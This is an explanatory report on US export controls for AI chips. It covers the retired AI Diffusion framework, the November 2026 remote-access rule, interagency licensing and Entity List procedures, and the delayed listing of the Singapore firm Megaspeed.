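The AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 applied TPP limits to whole countries. It required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with broad exceptions for 18 close allies. Most other countries outside the arms-embargo group were each allowed 790 million TPP through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H200s, although approved data-center operators could get more. Small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 H200s per buyer each year, didn't count toward this limit. BIS wanted worldwide licensing because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in countries without controls to buy chips they couldn't get at home.

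The framework also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. A cluster of 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of its top speed would need nearly ten months to perform that many. BIS aimed to keep such weights out of other countries unless the people holding them met strict security conditions.

BIS issued the framework a week before President Biden left office and gave companies until May 15, 2025 to comply so that they could study it and comment. The delay also gave the next administration time to drop it. On May 13, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework.

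An announcement can't repeal a regulation, so the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Companies had to trust that BIS wouldn't change its mind, though the government generally has five years to seek penalties for a violation. BIS had also included some older requirements in the new text, and according to Morrison Foerster, it was unclear which of them still applied. One example was the license requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which BIS restated on May 31, 2026. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disagreed over whether there had ever been a gap.

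The November 2026 rule formally ended the framework. It removed the worldwide license requirement, the entry for model weights and several license exceptions. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept an exception that lets companies send advanced chips abroad for certain development and manufacturing work without a license. More importantly, BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without that scope, suppliers could probably avoid the new license requirement for Malaysia by shipping straight from Taiwan.

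### The November 2026 rule

Renting out computing power still isn't an export under American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took that position in an advisory opinion in 2009 and repeated it in 2014. The license requirement in its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore applies to the chips and depends on what their supplier knows about the data center's customers. Under the Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, concludes that the rule narrows the earlier position without entirely overturning it. The rule calls AI "SI," for "super intelligence," following a presidential order.

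The text of the restriction covers sales to data centers anywhere that serve companies from embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as a restriction on sales to data centers in those countries.

The threshold for "significant" computing power is 12 million TPP, about 760 H200s or 333 B200s. At 16 bits, that is 750,000 trillion operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at 40 percent of its top speed, would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations in the Diffusion framework. So BIS set the threshold well below what a developer would need to train a frontier model in a useful time. A low threshold makes more sense if the worry is that Chinese companies will rent many modest clusters, or use them to run existing models.

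But the threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of data centers that their operator has networked to work as a unit. A Chinese company that rents 700 H200s at each of ten sites that aren't networked together might stay outside the rule. It would struggle to train one large model across them, since that would probably require networking them, but it could run copies of a finished model at all ten. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as points companies should consider commenting on.

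BIS will review these applications case by case, but a Chinese company that wants to put its own H200s in a Malaysian building faces a presumption of denial. The rules are therefore stricter on owning chips than on renting them. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems," the software that picks what to show people on shopping sites and social media. A tenant can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model, so the exemption works only if somebody checks what the tenant is running.

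Foreign chip suppliers and data center operators that need a license can't rely on the usual allowance for products with a small share of American content. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from November 19 to get a license or "face future export restrictions." The law firm Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's statements about the legal status of such arrangements contestable. Operators could fairly point out that BIS had said in published opinions that renting was outside the rules.

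The second new requirement covers all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them, with an exception for American companies. BIS cites a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. Megaspeed, the company suspected of selling Chinese firms remote access to American chips, is based in Singapore, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

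Under the exception, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive the chips in these countries without this license, provided the supplier reports the shipments. An American cloud company can install them in a Malaysian data center while a Malaysian competitor must wait for BIS to grant a license. The exception does not cover the data-center requirement, so the American company would still need a license to serve large Chinese customers.

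The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Marco Rubio currently holds both posts, so the Secretary would consult the same person either way. The provision doesn't require Commerce to consult Defense or Energy. BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls.

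A third part of the rule covers chip factories. Manufacturers already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip for data centers unless its designer was on an approved or authorized list or they could show otherwise. BIS has now given them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer is in a country where such chips require a license. This will make it harder for a Chinese designer to pass off an AI processor as another kind of chip.

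The 90 days for existing data centers run out on February 17, 2027, only four weeks after the comment period ends, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the threshold.

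## How a license application is decided

Existing data centers have 90 days to get a license, and the departments may take up to 90 days to decide an application or send it to the president. An operator could therefore count on a decision by the February 17 deadline only if it applied on the day the rule took effect. Even then, the decision could come later, because the 90-day clock can be paused and the president has no deadline.

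The 90-day limit comes from President Clinton's 1995 Executive Order 12981, *Administration of Export Controls*. The order also set out the series of committees through which departments still escalate disagreements over licenses. ECRA kept the procedure in 2018.

### Ninety days, step by step

Suppose an American supplier wants to send 2,000 advanced chips to a Malaysian data center with a large Chinese tenant. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the bureau (BIS) nine days after it enters the application in its electronic system to check how the supplier classified the chips, ask for missing documents, and either decide the case or refer it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Those departments can waive their review of routine types of application, but they would be very unlikely to do so for this one.

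The three departments get the file at the same time and have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and the regulation behind them. A department that misses the deadline, or objects without that legal basis, counts as having no objection to whatever BIS decides.

During those 30 days, expert groups chaired by the State Department can discuss applications that involve missiles, nuclear technology, chemical and biological weapons, or remote-sensing spacecraft. The regulations list no such group for chips, so the departments might not discuss a chip sale with each other until they formally disagree.

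If the departments disagree, the application goes to the Operating Committee (OC), where civil servants from Commerce, Defense, State and Energy meet under a chair appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. The supplier can make its case in person at an open session. A department can appeal the chair's decision to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy (ACEP), made up of political appointees at about the rank of assistant secretary. Further appeals go to the Export Administration Review Board (EARB), where the four departments' secretaries vote, and then to the president.

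| Step | Days allowed | Running total | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | 9 | 9 | BIS |
| Recommendations | 30 | 39 | Defense, State, Energy |
| Operating Committee decision | 14 | 53 | The chair |
| Appeal to the ACEP | 5 | 58 | Any department that disagrees |
| ACEP decision | 11 | 69 | Majority vote |
| Appeal to the EARB | 5 | 74 | Head of a dissenting department |
| EARB decision | 11 | 85 | Majority vote |
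| Appeal to the president | 5 | 90 | Head of a dissenting department |

Appeal deadlines are counted in calendar days, so a Pentagon analyst who learns on a Thursday that the chair has approved a sale has until Tuesday to write an appeal, find its legal basis, and get it signed by a Senate-confirmed official or someone properly acting in that job. The next two appeals each need a letter from the head of the department. If nobody appeals in time, the latest decision is final.

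A refusal takes longer to become final. BIS has five days to tell the supplier that it intends to deny the license, and the supplier has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS changes its mind, the denial becomes final on the 45th day after the notice, and the supplier has another 45 days to appeal.

### Why applications take longer

The clock for deciding an application stops while BIS waits for information from the applicant, while American officials check that the buyer is genuine, or while a foreign government considers whether to promise that the buyer will use the goods properly. It also stops during required consultations with other governments and during Congress's notice period for certain sales. If BIS warns that it intends to refuse the application, the clock can also stop while the supplier and its customer negotiate changes.

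BIS can also return an application "without action," which is much more common than a denial. In fiscal 2023 it returned 4,998 applications and denied 580, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. If an exporter fixes the problem and applies again, a new 90-day period begins.

Checks on buyers can't explain much of the delay. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed only 54 checks before shipment in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*, and it processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025.

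A bigger reason is that nothing happens automatically when BIS misses the limit. The application isn't approved by default, even though another department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. Clinton's order also states that it gives companies no rights they can enforce against the government.

BIS took an average of 38 days to process an application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in calendar 2024 and 62 in 2025. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), compares the 2023 and 2025 figures and attributes the slowdown to the bureau's current leadership. The comparison omits 2024, when the average had already reached 60 days under President Joe Biden. BIS points out that 62 days is well under 90 and that the government shut down for 43 days in late 2025.

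The official average processing time covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose BIS handles 30,000 routine applications in 60 days each and leaves 1,000 difficult ones pending for a year. The average stays at 60 days until BIS decides those 1,000, and then rises only to about 70.

Exporters of advanced technology describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* covers 31 American exporters, about two-thirds of them in the chip industry, surveyed in early 2026. More than half said their reviews took over 180 days on average, and a third reported more than 300. The sample is small, and companies with complaints were probably more likely to respond. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026) reports that some applications have been pending for one to two years.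 The council represents American companies that do business in China, so it also has an interest in faster licensing.

Applications involving China were slow even before the recent troubles. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, testified that they took about 77 days in fiscal 2022, compared with about 40 for all applications, the South China Morning Post reported. By the first half of 2025, even chip licenses for allies such as Canada and Japan took 76 days on average, according to industry figures in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

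### Who wins a disagreement

The OC chair normally decides alone after considering the departments' recommendations. The chair is a Commerce employee but doesn't represent the department on the committee, because Commerce sends a separate member.

There are exceptions for commercial communications satellites and for the technology in the hottest parts of jet engines. ECRA added "emerging or foundational technology", and under the U.S. Code the committee "may" decide all three by majority vote. BIS doesn't seem to have classed AI chips as an emerging technology for this purpose. By September 2023 it had identified 46 technologies under the relevant part of ECRA, counting 45 as multilateral controls and one as an American-only control that had expired. The October 2022 chip controls were American-only and still in force, so they were apparently not on the list.

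The two higher committees vote, and each of the four departments has one vote. The intelligence agencies and the Joint Chiefs of Staff can attend but not vote. Clinton's order has no rule for ties. Mi-Yong Kim, who chaired the OC from 2015 to June 2021, says in Bass, Berry & Sims' *Behind The Curtain At Commerce’s Operating Committee* that in practice a tie at the ACEP leaves the OC chair's decision standing.

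Suppose Defense alone opposes the Malaysian sale and the chair approves it. Defense can appeal to the ACEP, where it loses 3–1. It probably loses 3–1 at the EARB too, since the secretaries are likely to vote as their subordinates did. The Secretary of Defense can then write to the president. Defense can therefore delay the decision from day 53 to day 90 and make the president take responsibility for it, but can't stop the license by itself.

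If Defense, State and Energy all oppose the sale and only Commerce wants it, the chair can still approve it. Any of the three can appeal to the ACEP, where together they would win 3–1. Commerce would then have to take the case to the cabinet secretaries, and to the president if it lost again. But if none of the three appeals within five days, the supplier gets its license.

The chair has the most power when the departments split evenly. If Defense and State oppose a sale while Commerce and Energy support it, the ACEP ties and the chair's decision stands, whether it was an approval or a denial. Energy's main concern is nuclear weapons, but its vote could decide a chip case, because joining Defense and State would give them a 3–1 majority against the sale.

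Departments can also take a license matter directly to the EARB. Clinton's order requires the Secretary of Commerce to bring a matter before the board at the request of another board member or the head of any other department with an interest in it, such as Treasury. On these referrals, though, the board only makes recommendations to the Secretary.

Marco Rubio, with his two posts, could vote on a case at the board and then advise the president on the appeal.

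### How many cases go up the ladder

Kim estimated that about 1 percent of applications traditionally reached the OC, and that 5 to 10 percent of the OC's decisions went on to the ACEP. BIS processed almost exactly 38,000 applications in fiscal 2023. At Kim's rates, about 380 of them would have reached the OC and 19 to 38 would have reached the ACEP, but the actual numbers were higher.

| | Applications | Cases at the OC | Cases at the ACEP |
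|---|---|---|---|
| Kim's estimate, for 38,000 applications | 38,000 | 380 | 19–38 |
| Fiscal 2023, actual | 37,943 | 614 | 45 |
| 2025, if the 2023 rates still held | 30,500 | about 490 | about 36 |

Disputes are probably much more common for chips than these totals suggest. About half of the 2023 applications were for military parts, firearms, and spacecraft equipment that BIS took over from the State Department's list. Many were probably routine sales, since 92 percent of the applications for military parts were approved.

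New rules also tend to produce disputes. Kim recalled that the OC's caseload grew sharply after the government restricted sales to Huawei and other Chinese companies in 2019 and 2020, because the rules didn't make clear what officials should approve. The same thing happened after the October 2023 chip rules. Eileen Albanese, a senior BIS official, described the committee as overwhelmed and "never designed to handle a large quantity of cases in dispute" in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Fixing Chip Licensing Delays, Not Approving ‘Many’ Huawei Applications, Official Says* (2024). The November 2026 rule on data centers may well add to the caseload, because case-by-case review leaves the departments more to argue about than a presumption of denial does.

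### The argument over the chair

Many critics in Congress think the chair gives Commerce too much weight and Defense too little. The Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued in a report on BIS that Commerce may be abusing its position as both chair and member to override other departments. The report quotes Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, who thought the bureau saw itself more as a promoter of exports than as a security regulator. Steve Coonen, a former adviser at the Pentagon's export-control agency, asked why officials expected China's leaders to honor the conditions on a license. If he is right to doubt that they will, approving a sale with conditions is a poor compromise when Defense wants a refusal.

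The report also gives BIS's numbers for fiscal 2017, when 336 applications went to the OC. The chair decided 112 of them without agreement among the departments, approving 66 and denying 46. In 18 cases the chair went against the majority. Decisions without agreement rose by 60 percent over the next two years, which would put them at about 180 in fiscal 2019.

Kim defends the arrangement, comparing the chair to a judge who applies the existing rules to the facts. She argues that a department that dislikes the result should get the rules changed. She writes that having a civil servant as chair keeps the decision out of politics and prevents any single department from dominating. She maintains that the chair departed from Defense's recommendation only when the facts or the regulations didn't support a denial. Kim was the chair for six years, so she is partly judging her own decisions, and she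 later worked for a law firm that advises exporters.

Neither side's evidence establishes how often Commerce wins disputes with Defense. Kim writes that the vast majority of the chair's decisions in recent years followed unanimous recommendations, but in fiscal 2017 one case in three ended without agreement. However, the chair denied 41 percent of the disputed applications that year, which suggests that the chair does not simply favor exports. The figures don't show which department lost in each case, or whether the 18 decisions against the majority were approvals or denials.

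During the House debate in the Congressional Record's *Review of Interagency Dispute Resolution Process* (2024), Representative Rich McCormick misread the 60 percent increase in decisions without agreement as meaning that BIS had ignored everyone else's objections 60 percent of the time. He also cited a six-month period in 2020 and 2021 when BIS denied less than 2 percent of licenses, a figure that leaves out applications returned without action. Estevez counted those in his figures for China in fiscal 2022, which put refusals and returns together at about 30 percent.

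The critics' best point may be that the five-day deadline for appeals is too short. When three departments oppose the chair, they have the votes to win at the ACEP, so the chair prevails only if they don't appeal. The House report argues that five days isn't enough time to do the analysis and paperwork for a complicated case. Departments took 17 cases to the ACEP in fiscal 2017. This low number could mean that overruled departments usually accepted the chair's reasoning, as Kim's supporters might argue, or that they ran out of time, as critics might.

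McCormick's bill would make the OC vote on matters relating to Russia and to countries under a comprehensive US arms embargo, including China. The chair would decide only when there was no majority. The House passed the bill in March 2024, but it didn't become law. McCormick introduced a new version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 7962* (2026), in March 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44–0 to send it to the full House, according to the committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). In June he proposed adding the same change to the annual defense bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

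The change would be smaller than the debate suggests. Defense would still lose when it stood alone, and the chair would still decide after a 2–2 split. The result would change when the other three departments opposed Commerce and the chair sided with Commerce, which happened at most 18 times in fiscal 2017. The three would then win at the OC, and Commerce would be the one with five days to appeal. It is unclear whether a sale to a Malaysian data center with Chinese tenants would count as a matter relating to China.

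Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals, would instead strengthen Commerce's political leadership. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Led by Project 2025 Contributors, BIS Resumes Certain Licenses* (2025), the plan would give the head of BIS, rather than the assistant secretary, "lead authority" over license disputes before they went higher.

### Decisions outside the ladder

These voting rules apply only once the departments disagree about an application and it reaches the OC. If BIS doesn't refer an application, or the departments all recommend approval and BIS then leaves it unsigned, the committee has no dispute to hear. Defense can't appeal either, because the chair hasn't decided anything.

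In February 2025 BIS put license applications on hold during a policy review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025). The bureau hoped processing would slowly return to normal as political appointees arrived.

An application can also be held up near the end of the review. The BIS Licensing Efficiency Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, lists the internal stages that BIS would have to report on. After a licensing officer signs off on an application, someone has to countersign it and then validate it. The bill also lists a category for applications "on hold without action." Several companies in the CSIS survey said that applications for China appeared to be stuck at final approval while staff waited for guidance from BIS's leaders. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median review of 210 days, compared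 with 135 for the others, though only 27 companies gave answers that CSIS could compare.

Companies can't see how BIS handles their applications, so they may be mistaken about the reason for a delay, and some sales to China need a longer review anyway. But an instruction to wait from BIS's political leaders would explain why an application could pass every technical check and still go undecided. Such an instruction would also be easy to give, because licensing officers work for those leaders, who wouldn't need to write a rule or persuade another department.

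Leaders can also change how officials use their discretion. BIS reported that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties that need a license for controlled goods. From April through December 2025, BIS granted 16. The annual rate fell from roughly 500 to about 20, which BIS presents as the end of "rubber-stamping." The figures cover only approvals, so they don't show how many other applications BIS refused, returned or left pending.

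Officials who hold an application don't have to give reasons, as they would for a denial, and they can release the license later if a trade negotiation goes well. The delay mostly hurts the exporter, who can't tell a customer whether to wait or buy from someone else. CSIS found that some companies had hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn where their applications stood, which smaller companies are less able to do.

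A bill from Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, would direct BIS to keep to the 90-day limit for decisions, report more to Congress, and undergo an audit of its license reviews, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog*. A firm deadline would help with routine sales to allies. It might do less for a company waiting to sell advanced chips to China, because officials who reach day 90 without instructions could refuse the license or return the application.

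## How a company is put on or taken off the Entity List

Putting a company on the Entity List affects everything it later tries to buy from American suppliers, whereas a license decision covers only the sales in one application. According to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026), the US government first published the list in 1997 to flag buyers that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programs. A later rule (Federal Register, 2008) widened the grounds for listing and confirmed that listed parties could ask to be removed.

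### What a listing does

Each entry states which goods need a license and how officials will review applications. An entry can cover every item subject to US export rules, including spare parts that other companies can buy without a license. The regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also bar listed companies from using nearly all license exceptions. The license requirement applies whether the listed company is the buyer, a middleman or the final user, so the company can't avoid it by ordering through a distributor.

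BIS can still license sales to listed companies, but it has become much less willing to grant licenses since 2025. It also tells American companies to treat any dealing with a listed party as a warning sign, so some suppliers probably avoid even legal sales.

Officials can list a company if they reasonably believe that it is acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. They don't have to prove that it broke the law. This low standard makes the list useful against suspected smuggling, which can take years to prove in court, but it also makes it easier to list an innocent company. BIS can publish the entry without warning the company.

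Listed companies can try to evade the restrictions by changing their names. Koren, in *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, gives the example of Tenco Technology, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to obtain American electronics for Iranian weapons. BIS updated the entry in 2022 and 2024 as the company took new names. Subsidiaries are a similar problem. BIS introduced a rule in 2025 that covered them automatically, but suspended it soon afterward.

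### How the committee votes

The End-User Review Committee (ERC) decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives seats to Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and to Treasury "where appropriate," but does not specify who decides when that is. Commerce chairs the committee. Any member can propose a listing to the chair, who circulates the proposal to the other members. The committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates it, unless every member agrees to wait.

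Adding a company takes a majority, while removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

The same departments also keep a list of trusted foreign buyers, called validated end users, who can receive specified goods without a separate license for each order. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, adding a buyer to that list takes a unanimous vote and removing one takes a majority, the reverse of the rules for the Entity List.

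| Votes in favor | List a company | Take a company off the Entity List | Admit a trusted buyer | Drop a trusted buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If Defense wants to list a Malaysian data center company that it suspects of smuggling chips, but no other agency agrees, Defense loses the vote 3–1. It can then appeal to the ACEP, the EARB and finally the president, as in a license dispute.

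If State joins Defense, the vote is 2–2. Ties in license cases favor the Operating Committee's chair, but a proposed listing that has no majority by the deadline automatically goes to the next level. If Energy also joins, the three departments can list the company over Commerce's objection.

A year later the company replaces its managers and asks to come off the list. Commerce, State and Energy agree, but Defense still distrusts the owners, and its single vote keeps the company listed. Defense could also stop the company from becoming a validated end user.

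It therefore takes three departments to tighten the rules for a company and all four to loosen them. When the departments disagree, a listed company stays listed, and a company seeking trusted-buyer status doesn't get it. The argument for this default is that officials can take a company off the list later but can't recall a chip that has reached a military laboratory. However, a wrongly listed company may have lost its suppliers and customers by the time it is removed.

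A single department can veto a removal only in the ERC. Any department that favors removal can appeal to the ACEP and then to the EARB, neither of which needs a unanimous vote. In the Malaysian example, Commerce could appeal and probably win 3–1 at the ACEP, and Defense would then have to appeal to the EARB. The company can submit a removal request with evidence, but it can't appeal the decision within the Commerce Department.

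Read literally, the unanimity rule also covers changes that make a listing stricter, so one department could have blocked adding the new names to Tenco's entry, at least until the others appealed.

Treasury votes on only some cases, and its vote can change the result. If State, Defense and Treasury want to list a company and Commerce and Energy don't, the company is listed by a vote of 3–2. Without Treasury, the vote is tied 2–2 and the case goes to a higher level.

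The appeal deadlines are the same as for licenses, so even a case that departments appeal at every level should reach the president about 67 days after the chair circulates it. That allows 30 days for the ERC's vote, 11 each for the ACEP and the EARB, and five for each of the three appeals.

The regulations are not quite consistent about whether the committee must make every decision about the list. *Supplement No. 5* says that it "will make all decisions," but the main section on the Entity List says only that it "generally makes decisions." BIS repeated the looser wording in a September 2025 rule in the Federal Register. "Generally" may allow the president or the Secretary of Commerce to act without a committee vote, which could matter if a foreign government demanded a company's removal as part of a trade deal.

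BIS removed one entry under China on November 10, 2025, the day its suspension of the subsidiaries rule took effect. The summary in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) attributes the finding to BIS and doesn't mention the committee. BIS writes all these notices itself, so this wording isn't strong evidence that it skipped the vote.

### Where a proposal can get stuck

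The 30-day limit starts only when the chair circulates a proposal, and the rules set no deadline for circulating it. A chair can therefore prevent a vote by holding a proposal back, and a department cannot appeal the delay because it can appeal only the outcome of a vote.

The second gap comes after the vote. BIS drafts and publishes the new entry, again with no deadline. The decision doesn't bind exporters until BIS publishes the entry. Publication should be quick, because the committee's decision counts as clearance by all the departments and the text skips the usual interagency review. Commerce has one of the four or five votes on whether to list a company, but it controls the timing before and after the vote.

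Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* suggests that officials have used the second gap on a large scale. According to two unnamed people, an interagency committee approved listing the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and other companies in 2025, but BIS hadn't published the entries by June 2026. The backlog covered more than 100 companies. The sources said the delay was because the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. One source said that some of the unlisted companies were suppliers for Russian drones recovered in Poland, according to Malay Mail's version of the story (2026).

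The committee's votes aren't public, but additions to the list are, and BIS had made none since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Koren links the pause to the October 2025 summit in Busan between President Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping, after which Commerce stopped taking export-control actions that affected China.

The committee can also act more quietly by having BIS send "is informed" letters to a company's suppliers. The chair prepares each letter, and a deputy assistant secretary at BIS signs it. The letters would cause less offense abroad than a public listing, and some companies waiting to be listed may already face restrictions from such letters.

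### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the center of the dispute between Treasury and Commerce, began as an offshoot of a Chinese video game business. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited by Liang, and it became Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips. American investigators suspected that some of those chips had gone to China, but Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

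Hindustan Times' *‘Commerce has the pen’* (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties demanded answers from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the approval of $4 billion in Nvidia sales to Megaspeed. License records are confidential, so it is hard to tell what "approval" means here. Before the November 2026 data center rule, a company in Singapore generally needed a license for these chips only if it had a Chinese parent. Megaspeed's ownership, which investigators were also examining, was therefore important to whether its purchases were legal.

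The Department of Justice (2026) published the official timeline on November 17 in a joint statement with Commerce. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed. The next month Nvidia stopped selling to the company, and BIS agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and didn't mention the Entity List.

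黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, summarizes a less flattering account of the handover from The New York Times. In that account, Commerce halted its inquiry and passed the case to Justice after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and told them that senior Commerce officials had agreed to it. Commerce officials denied that those superiors had told investigators to share information with Nvidia or had interfered in the case. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, dates the contact to August 2025 and identifies the lawyer as Tim Teter and one of the officials as Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. The joint statement presents the transfer as the next step after the June visit. In both accounts Justice took over in 2025, and they differ mainly on why.

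Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Beijing denies it, and the Justice Department had reached no public conclusion by mid-November. The relationship bears on the official decisions because it raises the question of why Nvidia approached the government about Megaspeed. House investigators asked Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to do so as a favor to her. Teter answered that one "must consider the possibility," according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), but he apparently had no direct knowledge of a favor.

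A classified memo about the relationship also reached Trump, Lutnick and other officials in May 2026, according to Axios. If the report is correct, senior officials had a specific security warning about Megaspeed six months before BIS listed it.

### The months of delay

*Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, Axios, November 11, 2026) is the fullest account of the delay. It cites six unnamed officials or other high-level sources, some of whom heard the discussions and others of whom were only briefed on them. They said that Trump approved action against suspected chip smuggling in May, in August and on November 5, and that Lutnick held it up each time.

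On November 5, by this account, Lutnick met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in the White House Situation Room. Bessent asked why Commerce had resisted, and the others sided with him. Lutnick seemed to agree but muttered that he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the restrictions would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the others, and then told them to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back."

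Commerce's spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the rest. Reuters' *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026) repeated the Axios account but did not confirm it. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), an earlier Axios story that day, reported that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Lutnick and his advisers about Megaspeed since the fall of 2025, and that Kessler had heard repeated warnings in deputies' meetings. Those details also come from unnamed sources, who seem to be largely Lutnick's opponents.

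Part of this account is on the record. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Bessent made his "Commerce has the pen" complaint on CNBC two days later and named Treasury, State, Defense and the Trade Representative as supporters of the listing. According to *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026), Republican Senator Pete Ricketts also wrote publicly that State, Treasury and Defense had supported it.

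Commerce could not have defeated that group in a vote. The Trade Representative has no seat on the ERC, and Bessent didn't mention Energy. If Treasury took part, then Treasury, State and Defense had a 3–2 majority even if Energy backed Commerce. If Treasury didn't take part, the worst result for State and Defense was a 2–2 tie, which would have sent the case up a level. If the president had then approved the listing, nobody could have appealed further.

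So if Bessent and Ricketts are right, Commerce's influence must have come from something other than its vote. The chair may have kept a proposal from circulating, or the committee may have approved the listing and BIS left it unpublished, as it reportedly did with DeepSeek. Or no department may have submitted a formal proposal, in which case Treasury, State and Defense share the blame, since any ERC member can start the process. The public accounts don't show which of these happened, because they report what cabinet members said to each other, and "action" against smuggling in May or August may have meant something other than an Entity List proposal.

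In the Axios account, the National Security Council has a larger role than in Bessent's CNBC interview, which alone could suggest that the dispute never reached the president. If the Axios sources are right, the principals met and the president decided, but the listing still depended on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Lutnick, opposed it. Trump could have given Lutnick a deadline or fired him, but no other department could publish the entry.

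Trump's own behavior makes it less clear that Lutnick defied him. Trump later backed Lutnick in public, saying that he understood both sides and that Lutnick was just being careful not to upset China, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). One Axios source said that Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change his mind about the restrictions. Trump may have approved action when most of his cabinet was in the room, then tolerated delay when Lutnick raised the risk to trade talks. The wider freeze on listings supports this reading, since it held up more than 100 companies unconnected to Megaspeed.

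Commerce didn't need to wait for the Justice Department to finish its criminal investigation, because the standard for a listing is far lower than for a conviction. A listing can alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since BIS agents visited in June 2025.

It is uncertain how much harm the delay did. Nvidia had already chosen to stop selling to Megaspeed, but its decision didn't bind other suppliers. Bloomberg's import total runs to November 2025, five months after Nvidia stopped, but doesn't show how much arrived in those months.

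### The listing of November 23

BIS announced the listing on November 23, 2026, 18 days after the Oval Office meeting that Axios described and ten days after Bessent's interview. Ricketts had just proposed a bill to make Commerce decide within 30 days, with temporary restrictions in the meantime. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new entries were the first additions since October 2025. Decisions on DeepSeek and CXMT were therefore evidently still pending.

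The rule names Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that BIS attributes the decision to the ERC, requires a license for everything subject to US export rules, and will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting chips, but doesn't say that they have done so.

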